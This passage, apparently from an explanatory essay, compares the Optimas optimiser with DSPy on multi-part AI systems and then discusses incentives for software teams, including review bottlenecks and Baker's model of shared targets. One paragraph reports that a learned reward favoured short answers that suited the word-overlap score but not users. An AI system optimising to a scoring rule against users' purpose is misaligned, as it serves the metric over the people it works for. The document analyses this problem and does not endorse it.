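| Answering questions that need several sources | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
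| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved scores on all five tasks. DSPy, a rival method, raised the score on the fourth task from 33.8 to 44.9 but lowered it on product recommendation from 21.2 to 18.2. Optimas's reported average gain over the best rival is 11.92 per cent, but this leaves out the 21.9 for product recommendation and the unoptimised system's 36.7 for code. Including them reduces the average gain to about 10.6 per cent. The gain in product recommendation is also uncertain, because the unoptimised system's score varied by 3.8 points.

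The learned rewards agreed with the final score on an average of 78 per cent of pairs, ranging from 65 per cent for medical questions to 91 per cent for code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge the same outputs, agreed on about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Because the local reward is wrong on roughly one pair in five, the check in step 4 is essential.

Even with perfect rewards, Optimas can get stuck too early because it changes one part at a time. This happens when the system would improve only if two parts changed at once, as with the two teams that each waited for the other to adopt a new data format.

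The final score can also be a poor measure of what users want. On the questions that need several sources, the learned local reward favoured short answers, and the optimised instruction limited their length. This suited the scoring rule, which compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, but a user who wanted an explanation might have preferred a longer one. Optimas ties the parts to the system's score, but somebody still has to check that the score fits the system's purpose.

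### What managers ask of each stage

When people do the work, managers can change the targets. If review is the bottleneck, a firm can limit how many code changes may wait for review. When the queue is full, programmers help with reviews or tests instead of starting new changes.

Suppose eight programmers each submit 1.5 changes a day, 12 in total, but the reviewers can handle only 10. If one programmer moves to reviewing and handles 2 changes a day, submissions fall by an eighth to 10.5 and review capacity rises to 12. The queue stops growing, and the firm merges 10.5 changes a day instead of 10, an increase of 5 per cent.

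Alenezi's simulation supports the idea. In it, AI-written code shortened the weaker team's delivery time only when the team didn't use the saved time to submit more changes. But a manager has to know where the bottleneck is and notice when it moves. Programmers can also get around a limit on the number of changes by making each one larger and so slower to review.

A limit on waiting work controls how much work arrives but not its quality. To improve quality, a firm can judge programmers by a later result, such as how many of their changes still work after 90 days. Programmers then have a reason to write code that is easy to check. Reviewers and testers also affect the result, so it is a shared target, and critics object that shared targets weaken individual accountability. Someone who does less work bears only a small part of the loss, and a careful programmer may be penalised for a colleague's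 mistake.

Baker's model can show how serious the objection is. In the earlier example, a measure that recorded only one of two equally valuable tasks achieved half of the possible surplus. Now suppose that n people are each paid an equal share of the full value they produce together. Each receives 1/n of the value that he adds, so he makes 1/n of the ideal effort on both tasks. The team achieves a share of

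2/n − 1/n²

of the possible surplus.

| People sharing the target | Share of the possible surplus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 19% |

The shared target works better than the distorted individual one in teams of two or three people, and worse in teams of four or more. If the individual measure were more distorted, the shared target would still be better in somewhat larger teams. The calculation assumes that people respond only to pay, so it probably exaggerates the loss from sharing a target in a small team whose members can see who is not helping.

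Defenders of shared targets can argue that individual accountability does little good if people are accountable for the wrong thing. Bing, for example, could have given a team full credit for the bug that raised queries and revenue. An employer can also pay each person the team's entire gain minus a fixed sum, so that nobody's incentive shrinks as the team grows. But each person's pay would then depend on everyone else's work, which adds the same kind of noise that made it hard for a thousand routers to learn from one shared reward.

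A compromise is to keep individual credit but make it depend on what happens later. A programmer might get credit for a merged change only if nobody has to repair it urgently within 30 days. This keeps responsibility clear and gives her a reason to care about the next stage. But like a count of reverts, it would miss damage that builds up slowly.
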